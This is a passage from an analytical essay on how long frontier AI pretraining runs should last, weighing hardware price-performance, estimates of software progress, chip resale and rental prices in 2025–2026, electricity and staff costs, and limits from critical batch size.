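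Using the extra chips well is harder. Google researchers tested a way to do this in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026). Their method splits the chips into groups that each train their own copy of the model and combine their results in the background. They kept total compute fixed and doubled the number of chips for half of that compute. Training time fell to 0.75 times the original, which is what perfect use of the extra chips would give, and test scores changed little. Ordinary training, which synchronises all the chips at every step, took 1.02 times as long with the extra chips as without them, because the extra chips were far apart and joining them to the run took time. In another test, the new method combined two types of Google's TPU chips in one run and roughly matched the results of a synchronised version. Both tests used models with only 2 billion parameters,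 so the results are encouraging but don't prove that adding chips mid-run works for leading models.

Number formats are a good test of Gwern's argument, because new chips often get much of their speed from lower-precision arithmetic. Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) reports that 4-bit arithmetic is twice as fast as 8-bit on its GB200 chips and three times as fast on its GB300 chips. A run that kept its 8-bit format after moving to these chips would miss that gain. But training was unstable when every linear layer, the type that does most of the computation, used 4-bit numbers, and Nvidia recommends keeping about 15 percent of the network in a more precise format.

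Nvidia has mostly tested switches in the other direction, from 4-bit to more precise formats. In the same paper, a 12-billion-parameter model trained in 4-bit on 10 trillion tokens ended with a loss (the error that training tries to reduce) about 1.5 percent worse than an 8-bit version. Switching to 16-bit after 8.2 trillion tokens closed the gap, but switching near the end closed only part of it, presumably because the training steps were by then too small. An upgrade can therefore come too late to have its full effect. It can also be unnecessary. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that switching to 8-bit after 19 trillion tokens improved the loss but not the scores on practical tasks, so Nvidia trained the final model in 4-bit throughout.

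Going back to a saved state doesn't always fix a run. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that training of a 550-billion-parameter model became unstable twice. Nvidia traced the first failure, after about 8 trillion tokens, to a lower-precision calculation it had used to save time. It went back to an earlier state, restored the more precise calculation and continued. It never found the cause of the second failure, at around 16 trillion tokens, and switching to 16-bit arithmetic didn't help. Nvidia stabilized the run by returning to the 15-trillion-token mark and starting the final phase of training early, and it shortened the run to 20 trillion tokens. A developer that planned to upgrade one model for years would be exposed to more failures like these.

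Changing the data is much more routine. Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 Ultra on a broad mix for the first 15 trillion tokens, then on higher-quality text. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, also had two pretraining phases, the second with an updated data mix. Planned phases like Nvidia's show that a run can continue on data it didn't start with, but not that a developer can use discoveries made mid-run.

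This matters for the limit because better data may account for most software progress, as Epoch AI has suggested. Suppose that half of the 2022 rate of software progress comes from improvements a run can adopt at any time, and half from improvements it must have from the start. With rising budgets and chips added mid-run, the optimal length is then about 13 months, compared with 10.2 months if a run can adopt no improvements after it starts and two years if it can adopt all of them. Even a substantial ability to upgrade would therefore lengthen the best run by only about a quarter.

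## The growth rates that set the limit, as measured now

The 8.6-month limit comes from two measured rates. In July 2025, Epoch AI put software progress at 3x a year and growth in hardware price-performance at 1.35x a year. The continuous rates are ln 3 = 1.10 and ln 1.35 = 0.30, which total 1.40, and 1/1.40 of a year is 8.6 months. Epoch AI carried the uncertainty in each rate (2x to 6x for software and 1.25x to 1.47x for hardware) through the same formula to get a 90 percent interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

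Software makes up nearly four-fifths of the total rate and causes most of the uncertainty. Varying hardware alone across its range moves the limit between 8.1 and 9.1 months, while varying software alone moves it between 5.7 and 12.1. (The slow ends of both ranges together give only 13.1 months, less than the published 14.2, probably because of rounding in the 2x.)

Epoch AI now has a better measurement of hardware progress. For software, published estimates run from about 1.6x to 60x a year, which would put the limit anywhere from 14 months down to less than 3 months. But only some of these estimates measure how much better a developer's methods would be if it started training later, which is the input the timing model requires.

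### Hardware: what buyers got for their money

The 2026 hardware estimate follows actual sales. For each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, Epoch AI added up the peak performance of the AI chips sold and divided it by what buyers paid for them:

price-performance in a quarter = Σ (peak performance × units sold) / Σ (price × units sold)

The sums cover 24 chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon, with prices in constant 2025 dollars. An exponential trend fitted to the twelve quarters grows by 49 percent a year, with a 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent. Counting hardware progress alone, this rate gives an optimal run length of 2.5 years, compared with 3.6 in the 2022 report. If software also improves 3x a year, raising hardware growth from 1.35x to 1.49x a year shortens the limit only from 8.6 months to 8.0, and the 90 percent interval for hardware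 growth gives limits of 7.5 to 8.5 months.

An average over all sales also rises when other buyers catch up, so it could mislead a developer who always buys the best chip. Their catching up doesn't seem to have made much difference. At the start of 2023, the Nvidia chip with the most performance per dollar was the H100, at 0.80 units on Epoch AI's scale. By the end of 2025 it was the GB300, at 2.33, which is growth of about 48 percent a year.

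Other choices affect the level of price-performance more than its growth. The prices cover the chip or module but not the server around it. Google and Amazon mostly use their own chips or rent them out, so Epoch AI used what they pay their manufacturing partners, which makes the chips look cheaper than they would be to an outside buyer. Inflation slightly affects the growth rate. For a developer whose budget is fixed in dollars not adjusted for inflation, the rate is 45 percent, which gives a limit of 8.2 months.

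The unit of performance also leaves out one kind of progress. Counted in bit-operations, an 8-bit operation is worth half as much as a 16-bit one, so a developer who moves from 16-bit to 8-bit training can double its FLOP/s with no change in this measure. The gain can be counted in either g_H or g_S, since the limit depends only on their sum, but it should be counted exactly once. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 essay, suggests that some high estimates of software progress may count it twice. When engineers get a coarser number format to work on a new chip, the saving is recorded as better software and again as a faster chip.

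### Waiting for a particular chip

The 49 percent is an average of very uneven growth. Performance per dollar grew by 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H100. The H100's performance per dollar rose by only about 12 percent over nearly two years. Then the GB200 went on sale with 1.9 times the H100's performance per dollar.

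A developer with a deadline has to choose between starting on today's chip and waiting for the next one. Suppose the deadline is 12 months away and a chip twice as good per dollar will arrive in 4 months. Starting now gives 12 months of work at today's speed, or 12 units. Waiting gives 8 months at double speed, or 16 units, so the developer should wait. If the chip will arrive in 7 months, waiting gives only 5 months at double speed, or 10 units, so the developer should start now.

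In general, if the new chip is m times as good and arrives after a wait of w, with a time D until the deadline, waiting is better when

m × (D − w) > D, or w < D × (1 − 1/m)

If new chips double compute per dollar, the developer should wait for them for at most half the time it has left. The GB300 offered about a third more compute per dollar than the GB200, which justifies a wait of up to 3 months with a 12-month deadline. The wait ends when the chips are installed and running, which can be well after the sale.

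Software keeps improving even while the chips on sale stay the same, which changes the calculation. Suppose software improves 3x a year and price-performance doubles once, at a known date, with flat prices before and after. If no new chip is coming, the best run lasts 1/g_S, or 10.9 months. If the new chip arrives between 10.9 and 2.5 months before the deadline, the developer should start on the day it arrives. If it arrives later, the developer should train for 10.9 months on the old chips.

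The best run lasts from 2.5 to 10.9 months, depending on the chip's release date, while the smooth model always gives 8.0 months. As Epoch AI expected, modeling hardware progress in steps doesn't change the upper limit much, raising it by about three months. But the smooth model is a poor guide for a developer planning a particular run when a new chip is coming.

### Software: estimates from released models

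Most estimates of software progress compare released models. This requires knowing each model's training compute, capability and release date, but developers often keep the training compute secret.

The 3x rate is close to the estimate in a 2024 paper by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, which fitted a statistical model to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. According to Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, they found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, a gain of 2.7x a year. Epoch AI reports that, with updated data, the 95 percent interval runs from 1.5x to 64x. The method assumes that all laboratories had equally good software at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that this could bias the estimate in either direction, and that the true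 growth rate could be as much as nine times slower.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to separate better methods from bigger runs. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into one capability score per model, then assumed

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the methods and data. To estimate k, they used three families of Meta's Llama models. Models in the same family share a training recipe, so differences between them come mainly from compute. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To gain that much from compute alone, a developer would have to multiply it by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

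The result depends heavily on which model family k comes from. The first Llama family gives 5x a year, Llama 2 gives 4x and Llama 3.1 gives 20x. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the last figure but found no strong reason to exclude it, so their full range is 1x to 50x.

The highest estimate is in Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. For each of a series of capability levels, Scher plotted the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, and fitted a line to estimate how fast the compute requirement fell. The weighted average of these rates is about 60x a year, and the median is 16x. Each line is based on only a few models, and one line implies a fall of 30,000x a year. Scher's overall guess was 20x a year, with an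 80 percent interval from 2x to 200x.

Anson Ho, the first author of both the 2024 and 2025 papers, reviewed this evidence for Epoch AI in 2026. Ho's best guess was 10x a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2x to 50x, though Ho acknowledged that the guess could easily change. The guess covers all training compute, including post-training (training done after pretraining, such as reinforcement learning). Ho's interval alone would put the limit anywhere from 2.8 to 11 months.

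### Retraining old methods

Another way to measure software progress is to train models with old and new methods and compare them. In *Pretraining Progress Is Mostly Data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a public training recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on combinations of the two. They compared the models on ten fairly easy tests. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest text cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12 compared with the oldest, and the newest recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7. Using both, the compute needed fell by a factor of 1.57 a year.

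That is well below the estimates from released models. The combined gain over six years is about 15-fold, whereas multiplying the two separate gains would give 44, so it isn't safe to multiply the gains from known improvements together. Small models may also miss gains that appear only in large ones. Patel and Han suggest that much of the research on model design has aimed to keep very large runs stable, a benefit that small tests can't show. But careful filtering of text may help small models more than large ones, which have room to learn from nearly everything.

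A much-cited demonstration gives a similar rate. Nanochat, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, matches the 2019 model GPT-2 on a set of tests for about one six-hundredth of the original training cost. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* includes a guess that cheaper hardware explains a factor of 6 and that better algorithms, engineering and data explain the remaining factor of 100. A 100-fold gain over seven years is 1.9x a year.

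In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT looked for the source of the historical gains. The 2024 paper implies that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The team first tried to explain this increase with ablations, experiments that change one part of a model at a time. They varied components of a small Transformer, such as the optimizer (the rule for adjusting parameters) and the method for representing word order, and measured the compute needed to reach a fixed error.

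Most of these improvements were worth less than a factor of two. Together with the switch from the older LSTM design to the Transformer, they were worth 7.9x, less than the 21.7x predicted by multiplying the separate gains. The team then added published estimates for improvements it had not tested: 3x for datasets, 2x for designs that use only part of the network for each token, and 1.6x for better ways of splitting text into tokens. This brought the total to about 76x, leaving a factor of 290 unexplained.

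They propose scale as the explanation. They trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and compared how quickly each improved with compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. (The 6.3-fold and 26-fold advantages in Epoch AI's summary come from an earlier draft.) But a Transformer stripped of most later improvements improved about as fast as a modern one as both grew, so those improvements gave about the same advantage at every size tested.

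Gundlach and colleagues then extended the trends to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they take as typical of notable models in 2023. At that scale, the move from LSTMs to early Transformers gives a 352x gain. The "Chinchilla" rule of 2022, which corrected the balance between model size and training data, gives another 3.7x, and everything else gives 2.6x. Multiplied together, the gains come to about 3,360x, or 2.1x a year. The first two changes, which depend on scale, make up 88 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale.

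The largest experiments used thousands of times less compute than the runs they are supposed to describe, so the extrapolation is long. The experiments also left out data and included no methods later than 2023. But the central finding doesn't depend on the exact multiples. If the Transformer's advantage grows with scale at all, some of what looks like yearly software progress comes from larger runs.

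### Which gains come from waiting

Gains that come from larger runs don't belong in g_S, because a developer doesn't get them by waiting. Gundlach and colleagues show how much these gains can distort a measured rate with the example of a developer who trains ever-larger Transformers with the same methods every year. The models' efficiency would appear to grow by 63 percent a year compared with an LSTM, but wouldn't grow at all compared with an ordinary Transformer. Only the comparison with the Transformer is relevant to when the developer should start, since nobody is considering an LSTM.

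Some scale-dependent methods should still count, however. A developer in 2016 would have gained about 77-fold, at the scale of 2017, by waiting for the Transformer. Such a method should count only once, when it first appears, by its gain at the size of run the developer is planning. If we replace the Transformer's 352x in the historical total with 77x, the total falls to about 730x, or 1.8x a year. This is a rough estimate because the two multiples refer to slightly different Transformers. With hardware improving 1.49x a year, the limit is then 12 months.

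Few years had growth close to the 1.8x average, because so much of it comes from one discovery. The smaller changes together gave 2.6x, which is only about 9 percent a year and would give a limit of about two years. Better data would shorten that limit considerably. Developers can rarely schedule a run around a future discovery, but if they know that a major new method is about to be ready, the rule for waiting for a chip also applies to the method. If it is ten times as efficient, it is worth waiting for through up to nine-tenths of the time left.

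Post-training is another reason to doubt the high rates. Epoch AI estimates the gain from the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, at about 10x on some tests. A developer halfway through pretraining when that technique appeared could have applied it after pretraining finished, without starting again. Progress in post-training therefore gives developers little reason to delay pretraining, even though an estimate like Ho's 10x should include it.

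Scher's 60x instead measures how quickly others can catch up with an existing model. They can train on the outputs of a larger model, which is called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the larger model's performance with 3 percent of the training compute. Such figures normally leave out the compute used to train the larger model. A company that only wants to match last year's best model can save a great deal by waiting, and should plan a short run. These savings aren't available to a company trying to build the best model in the world, because it has no better model to copy.

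### The limit at different rates

The table shows the limits these rates imply, with hardware improving 1.49x a year. The first column of results uses 1/(g_H + g_S), the same scenario as Epoch AI's 8.6-month figure. In the second, budgets grow 3.5x a year and new chips can join the run, but methods are fixed at the start. The 3.5x rate is the growth in training costs on Epoch AI's dashboard in November 2026.

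| Software progress per year | Where the rate comes from | Hardware and software only (months) | With growing budgets and added chips (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57x | Small models retrained with old and new methods | 14.1 | 9.8 |
| 2x | Low end of the main published ranges | 11.0 | 7.9 |
| 3x | Central estimate in the 2025 update | 8.0 | 6.1 |
| 6x | Capability scores, with compute separated out | 5.5 | 4.4 |
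| 10x | Best guess in 2026, including post-training | 4.4 | 3.7 |
| 50x | High end of the 2026 range | 2.8 | 2.5 |

The 3.5x fits the other trends, since 3.5 × 1.49 is 5.2 and training compute has grown about 5x a year. But part of the growth may come from longer runs, as with the 2022 investment rate. If budgets for chips grew only 2.5x a year, the 6.1 months would become 6.5.

For a leading developer deciding when to start pretraining, a rate between 1.57x and 3x a year seems most reasonable on evidence up to 2025. Tadepalli combined four measures of efficiency and got 2.5x a year, but gave half the weight to the cost of running models, which isn't relevant to the timing model. The other three measures concern training and average about 1.9x. The low end of the range is probably too low for the largest runs, because it comes from such small experiments. The full range puts the limit between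 8 and 14 months if only hardware and software improve, or between 6 and 10 months if budgets also grow and developers add chips.

### Choosing a length without knowing the rate

A developer can limit its losses from planning for the wrong row of the table. The loss formula from the basic model still applies, with g now the sum of the two rates. Suppose a developer trains for 8.0 months because it believes that software improves 3x a year. It gets 96 percent of the maximum effective compute per dollar if the true rate is 2x, 81 percent if it is 10x, and 44 percent if it is 50x.

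A shorter run of about 5.1 months is a better compromise over such a wide range. It gives at least 79 percent of the maximum compute at any growth rate from 2x to 50x, which is Ho's whole 80 percent interval. A developer who trusts the lower rates would give up some compute by choosing it, since the best run at 2x lasts 11 months.

Averaging the possible limits is a poor way to choose a training length. Suppose 2x and 10x are equally likely and the deadline is two years away. The limits are 11.0 and 4.4 months, which average 7.7 months. But a developer who must fix its start date now would get the most effective compute on average from a run of only 4.6 months. By the start of that run, methods and chips will be nearly 80 times as good if progress is fast, but only about six times as good if it is slow. The fast case therefore accounts for most of the average, and a short run is best in that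 case.

This is a risky way to choose, because a run length that does well on average can do badly in the slow case. At 2x, a 4.6-month run gets only about three-quarters of the maximum. But a developer doesn't have to commit so early. It can watch how methods improve over the first year and start once the time left falls to 1/g, using its latest estimate of g. This is easier with a distant deadline than with one eight months away.

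### If AI speeds up research

All these rates come from a period when people did most AI research. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an assessment of how fast the AI company Anthropic's models were improving, after 11 weeks with access to the company's internal data. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with much uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

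If software progress also became 1.9 times as fast, a rate of 3x a year would become 8x, and the limit would fall from 8.0 months to 4.8. The limit could fall further, because capability grows through both compute and software, and if compute did not speed up, software must account for the whole acceleration. Tadepalli calculates from Ho and colleagues' figures that software contributed about 52 percent of the earlier growth. For the total to grow 1.9 times as fast, software would then have to improve 2.7 times as fast, or 20x a year, which gives a limit of 3.5 months. METR thought the true acceleration could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, which gives limits of 5.6 to 2.1 months by the same calculation.

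These figures probably overstate how far the limit has moved for pretraining. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and METR warned that it might exaggerate the real improvement. Some of the gain may also come from post-training, which a run already under way can use. Outsiders can't tell how much, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a post by Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, who agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but wrote that it was hard to say exactly how much.

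If progress keeps accelerating, past averages will give limits that are too long. The g in 1/g is the rate at the start date, so a developer planning to start in 2027 needs the rate for 2027.

The model also assumes that better methods will arrive whether or not the developer starts its run. This fits a company that follows published research better than one whose own models help discover the methods. The models behind Anthropic's acceleration were unreleased, and three of them finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express. If Anthropic had postponed those runs to wait for better methods, it would also have postponed some of the research that produces them.

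## Reselling, renting and using more chips for less time

The basic model counts the whole price of the chips as a cost of a single run, as if the developer threw them away at the deadline. In practice, developers train the next model on them, use them to answer customers' queries (inference), or rent or sell them. If a run's cost includes only the value its chips lose during the run, a short run becomes cheap, and the optimal length in the basic model disappears.

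### Paying for the value a run uses up

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the hardware used to train OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy. But it puts the amortized cost of the training run, which includes only electricity and the value the hardware lost during training, at about $40 million.

They assume that hardware loses value at a continuous rate of 0.32 a year, which matches an older estimate of how fast chips improve per dollar. A chip then loses 28 percent of its value in a year. Leaving out electricity, a run of L years costs

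amortized cost = value of the chips at the start × (1 − e^(−0.32 × L))

The timing model can use the same formula with its own rate, g. If a dollar buys e^(gL) times as much computing speed at the deadline as it did at the start, a buyer at the deadline should pay only e^(−gL) for a dollar's worth of the old chips. The developer therefore spends 1 − e^(−gL) for each dollar of chips. In return it gets H(S) × L operations, and H(S) is H(T) × e^(−gL). Dividing one by the other gives

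compute per dollar = H(T) × L / (e^(gL) − 1)

Compute per dollar rises as L shrinks. The term e^(gL) − 1 equals gL × (1 + gL/2 + (gL)²/6 + …), so the L in front cancels, leaving H(T)/g divided by a bracket that is greater than 1 and falls toward 1 as the run gets shorter. Compute per dollar therefore approaches H(T)/g, which is e (about 2.7) times the basic model's maximum of H(T)/(e × g). There is no best length, because a shorter run always gets more compute per dollar.

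The table gives compute per dollar as a share of this ceiling, with hardware improving 1.49x a year. The last column shows effective compute, which includes software progress of 3x a year, with methods fixed at the start of the run. Better software doesn't lower the resale price here, since the next owner can use new methods on old chips.

| Run length | Whole price charged to the run | Chips resold | Chips resold, software improving |
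|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 1% | Over 99% | 98% |
| 1 month | 3% | 98% | 90% |
| 3 months | 9% | 95% | 72% |
| 8 months | 20% | 87% | 42% |
| 1 year | 27% | 81% | 27% |
| 2.5 years | 37% | 58% | 4% |

If the developer can resell its chips, hardware progress gives it little reason to shorten a run. Cutting a run from three months to a week gains about 5 percent from hardware progress alone, but 35 percent if software is also improving.

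A shorter run needs more chips, though, and someone has to pay for them up front. Training GPT-4 in half the time would have had about the same amortized cost but required $1.6 billion of hardware. If a developer can't raise that much, its constraint is the purchase price rather than the amortized cost, and the basic model is right even though the chips keep some value afterwards.

The result also depends on reselling being free. Suppose that a fraction k of the resale value goes on fees, transport and idle time. Compute per dollar becomes H(T) × L / (e^(gL) − 1 + k), which has a best length again for any k above zero:

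| Resale value lost | Best length, hardware only | Best length, hardware and software |
|---|---|---|
| None | As short as possible | As short as possible |
| 1% | 4.1 months | 1.5 months |
| 10% | 11.8 months | 4.0 months |
| 50% | 23 months | 6.8 months |
| All of it | 30 months | 8.0 months |

Even a 1 percent loss on resale matters because chips lose only about 0.1 percent of their value in a day. A developer that used its chips for a day and then sold them would pay about nine times as much in selling costs as in lost value. Developers that move their own chips from one job to the next avoid most of the selling costs, so they are closer to the top row.

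Chips may also lose value more slowly than these formulas assume. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in AI companies, compared 2026 chip rents with what they would have been if chips lost value evenly over six years. Actual rents were 9 to 143 percent higher, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Slower depreciation makes training cheaper, but with free resale the shortest run is still best unless chips lose value more than twice as fast as price-performance improves.

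### Renting by the hour

Renting gives the same result as buying and reselling. One dollar's worth of new chips initially loses value at a rate of g dollars a year and computes at a rate of H(t). A rent that just covers the loss therefore buys H(t)/g operations per dollar. This is highest at the deadline, where it equals the ceiling H(T)/g. A renter who keeps the same chips from the start to the deadline pays a gradually falling rent that totals 1 − e^(−gL) for each dollar of chips, the same amount the reselling owner loses.

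Actual rents also cover interest, electricity and the provider's profit. These raise the hourly cost, but the developer pays them only while renting, so they lower the ceiling without favouring longer runs. Cottier and colleagues found that costs calculated from cloud prices were, on average, about twice the amortized cost of owning the hardware. At that ratio, even a developer that could neither reuse nor resell its chips should rent rather than buy for any run shorter than about two years.

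Sevilla and colleagues argued that renters should start late and use more chips, but only for runs that need a small fraction of the available capacity, and they said they had not studied renting in much depth. The condition matters because the largest runs need more chips than anyone can easily rent for a few days.

According to *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that also helps AI companies find chips to rent, most rentals are on contracts of at least six months, and large specialist providers prefer a year or more. AI laboratories dominate the market for four- and five-year contracts, which often cover 24,000 to 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or more. At 40 percent utilization, 48,000 of these chips would take 134 days to perform the roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for training Grok 4. Finishing in a week would require about 920,000 chips, and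 no provider would want to install that many for a one-week rental.

Minimum rental terms also weaken the incentive to keep training runs short. If the shortest contract lasts a year and the developer can't sublet, a one-month run costs as much as a twelve-month run. Like an owner who can't resell, the developer pays nothing extra to keep training until the contract ends.

Developers seem able to find other users for their chips at least some of the time. According to SemiAnalysis, renters have sublet parts of their clusters. In December 2026, World Journal's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失* described reporting by The Information on AI companies that were reselling unneeded capacity. One broker had expected companies to start renting out their clusters between training runs. Renting out clusters between runs is close to what the resale formula assumes, although a company reselling because it rented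 too much may have to accept a low price.

### A cluster that can't grow

The opposite case is a developer with a fixed number of chips, no way to get more, and no other use for the ones it has. Export rules or a long contract that it can't sublet could put a company in this position. Software progress is then the only reason to start later, and the best length is 1/g_S. If software improves 3x a year, this is 10.9 months, compared with 8.0 months for a developer that can also wait for better chips. If software improves more slowly, the best length can exceed a year, reaching 17 months at 2x a year and 27 months at 1.57x.

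This assumes that the developer leaves its chips idle until the run starts. A company that trains one model after another on the same cluster has to consider how long each model will be in use. If each run lasts L years, the methods behind its newest model are L years old at release and 2L years old when the next model replaces it, an average of 1.5 × L. If capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, as Ho and colleagues assumed, the average capability of the company's newest model is highest when L = 1/(1.5 × g_S), or 7.3 months at 3x a year.

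The longer limits disappear if the developer could earn money from its chips elsewhere. Each hour of training then costs the developer an hour of rent, just as it would if the developer were renting the chips. A chip shortage can therefore favour a longer run, because it stops the developer from getting more chips, but it can also favour a shorter one, because it raises the rent the developer could charge for the chips it has.

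### What rising rents do to the value of waiting

Until late 2025, waiting made renting cheaper, but by less than the formulas assume. According to the price history that accompanies SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, a one-year contract for Nvidia's H100 typically cost $2.70 to $3.40 per chip-hour in the first half of 2023 and $1.45 to $1.95 in October 2025. Going by the midpoints, rents fell by about 20 percent a year. They would have fallen by about 33 percent a year if they had followed the price-performance of new chips.

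The one-year H100 rental price then rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, about what it had been in the spring of 2024. Demand for inference grew so quickly that H100 rents didn't drop as the newer Blackwell chips arrived, as many people had expected. SemiAnalysis also reports that memory became much more expensive and that manufacturers raised server prices by more than their costs had increased. As a result, some operators delayed or abandoned new clusters, which left less capacity to rent.

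A renter gains from waiting only if software improves faster than rents rise. A developer that waited from October 2025 until March 2026 to sign a one-year H100 contract got 28 percent fewer chip-hours for its money. If software improves 3x a year, five months of progress makes each chip-hour worth 1.58 times as much, so the developer still gained 14 percent in effective compute per dollar. If software improves only 1.57x a year, each chip-hour is worth 1.21 times as much, and the developer lost 13 percent.

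Availability matters as much as price. By March 2026, no chips of any type were available on demand, and customers had booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September. SemiAnalysis had trouble finding even 64 H100s or similar chips, and half the providers it asked had nothing left. A one-in-eight chance of finding no chips in March would cancel the 14 percent gain expected by the developer in the example. Customers who had on-demand chips were unwilling to give them up, which makes sense if they doubted they could get them back.

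Rents stayed high for most of 2026. In mid-October, an index of actual H100 rentals was at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Rent for the newer B300 rose from $4.55 an hour in late November 2025 to $7.72 at the end of October 2026, according to an index from the startup Liquid Compute cited in The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*.

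By late November 2026, the B300's rental price had fallen to $7.19. New US export rules had left Asian data centres with capacity they had expected to rent to Chinese companies, which they were now offering to American buyers. The price was still 58 percent higher than a year earlier. Over that year, waiting to rent the same chip would have almost exactly broken even if software progress was 1.57x, and gained a factor of 1.9 if it was 3x.

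Contract prices for the B300 and GB300 also fell by 10 percent in November, according to SemiAnalysis figures in IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'*. If prices fell another 10 percent the next month and software improved 3x a year, a renter who waited that month would get 22 percent more effective compute per dollar. NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？* reports a larger drop, citing an executive at an inference company who told The Information that multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen by 30 to 40 percent within weeks.

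It is less clear that prices fell for the large clusters that leading developers need. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX rents chips and rents them out, said that prices were falling for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 chips, where network speed matters less, but rising significantly for large blocks with good networking. SpaceX has an interest in high prices for big clusters, and its own quotes for renting out Blackwell chips had dropped by about 30 percent, according to SemiAnalysis figures in NOWnews. Public price indexes can't settle the question, because developers negotiate most large contracts privately.

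The smooth g_H in the timing model is a poor guide for renters, because prices can rise by 38 percent in five months and then fall by 10 percent in one month. A renter deciding whether to wait a few months should use the prices it can get for delivery on each date. If it can agree now on a price for chips that arrive later, it can wait for better methods without risking a higher price.

### Electricity and staff

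Another objection is that the timing model leaves out electricity. Cottier and colleagues estimate that electricity averages 9 percent of the combined amortized cost of hardware and energy. For four models they studied in more detail, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, it was 2 to 6 percent of the full cost of development. They calculated these shares from power ratings, typical loads and industrial electricity prices because developers rarely publish their bills.

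The 9 percent share implies that a year's electricity costs roughly 3 percent of the hardware's value at the start of the run. Including this cost shortens the 8.0-month optimum by about five days. In the resale and rental cases, electricity adds about the same amount to every chip-hour, so it hardly affects the choice between using fewer chips for longer and more chips for less time.

Staff costs are a larger omission. Including shares in the company, they made up 29 to 49 percent of the development cost of the four models. But that figure covers all work from the first experiments to publication, and most of those people would still be on the payroll if the final run ended a month sooner.

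### Why runs can't shrink to a few days

Even a developer that could rent any number of chips couldn't finish training in an hour, because training isn't perfectly parallel. It is a sequence of steps, and each step depends on the result of the one before. Extra chips can process more data in each step, but past a certain point the extra data does little to reduce the number of steps.

McCandlish, Kaplan and colleagues (2018) measured this in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*. Each batch gives a noisy estimate of how the parameters should change. With a small batch, doubling the data removes a lot of noise and allows a better step. With a very large batch, the estimate is already accurate, so doubling the data mostly confirms it. They found that the steps and data needed to reach a given performance roughly follow

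(steps / minimum steps − 1) × (data / minimum data − 1) = 1

Training would need the minimum number of steps with enormous batches and the minimum data with tiny ones. The critical batch size is the minimum data divided by the minimum steps. Compute is proportional to data for a given model, so the last column of the table also shows how much compute increases.

| Batch size (critical size = 1) | Steps (minimum = 1) | Data (minimum = 1) |
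|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 5 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 11 |

Suppose that a run at the critical batch size uses 50 trillion tokens in batches of 50 million. At one second per step, its million steps take 11.6 days. With four times as many chips and batches four times as large, the run would take 625,000 steps, or 7.2 days, but would need 125 trillion tokens. The developer would pay for 2.5 times as much compute to save less than five days. Even with unlimited chips, the run couldn't take less than 5.8 days unless each step became faster.

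McCandlish and colleagues tested their formula on image classifiers, a small language model and game-playing systems, including one for Dota 2. The critical batch size varied greatly between tasks and grew during training as the models improved. Zhang and colleagues (2024, *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*) later trained language models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters and found that the critical batch size depends mainly on the amount of training data and little on model size.

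Larger models are generally trained on more data, which allows larger batches and so more chips, but this may not be enough to keep training time constant. If the critical batch size grows with the square root of the data, for example, a run with 100 times as much data can use batches ten times as large but still needs ten times as many steps.

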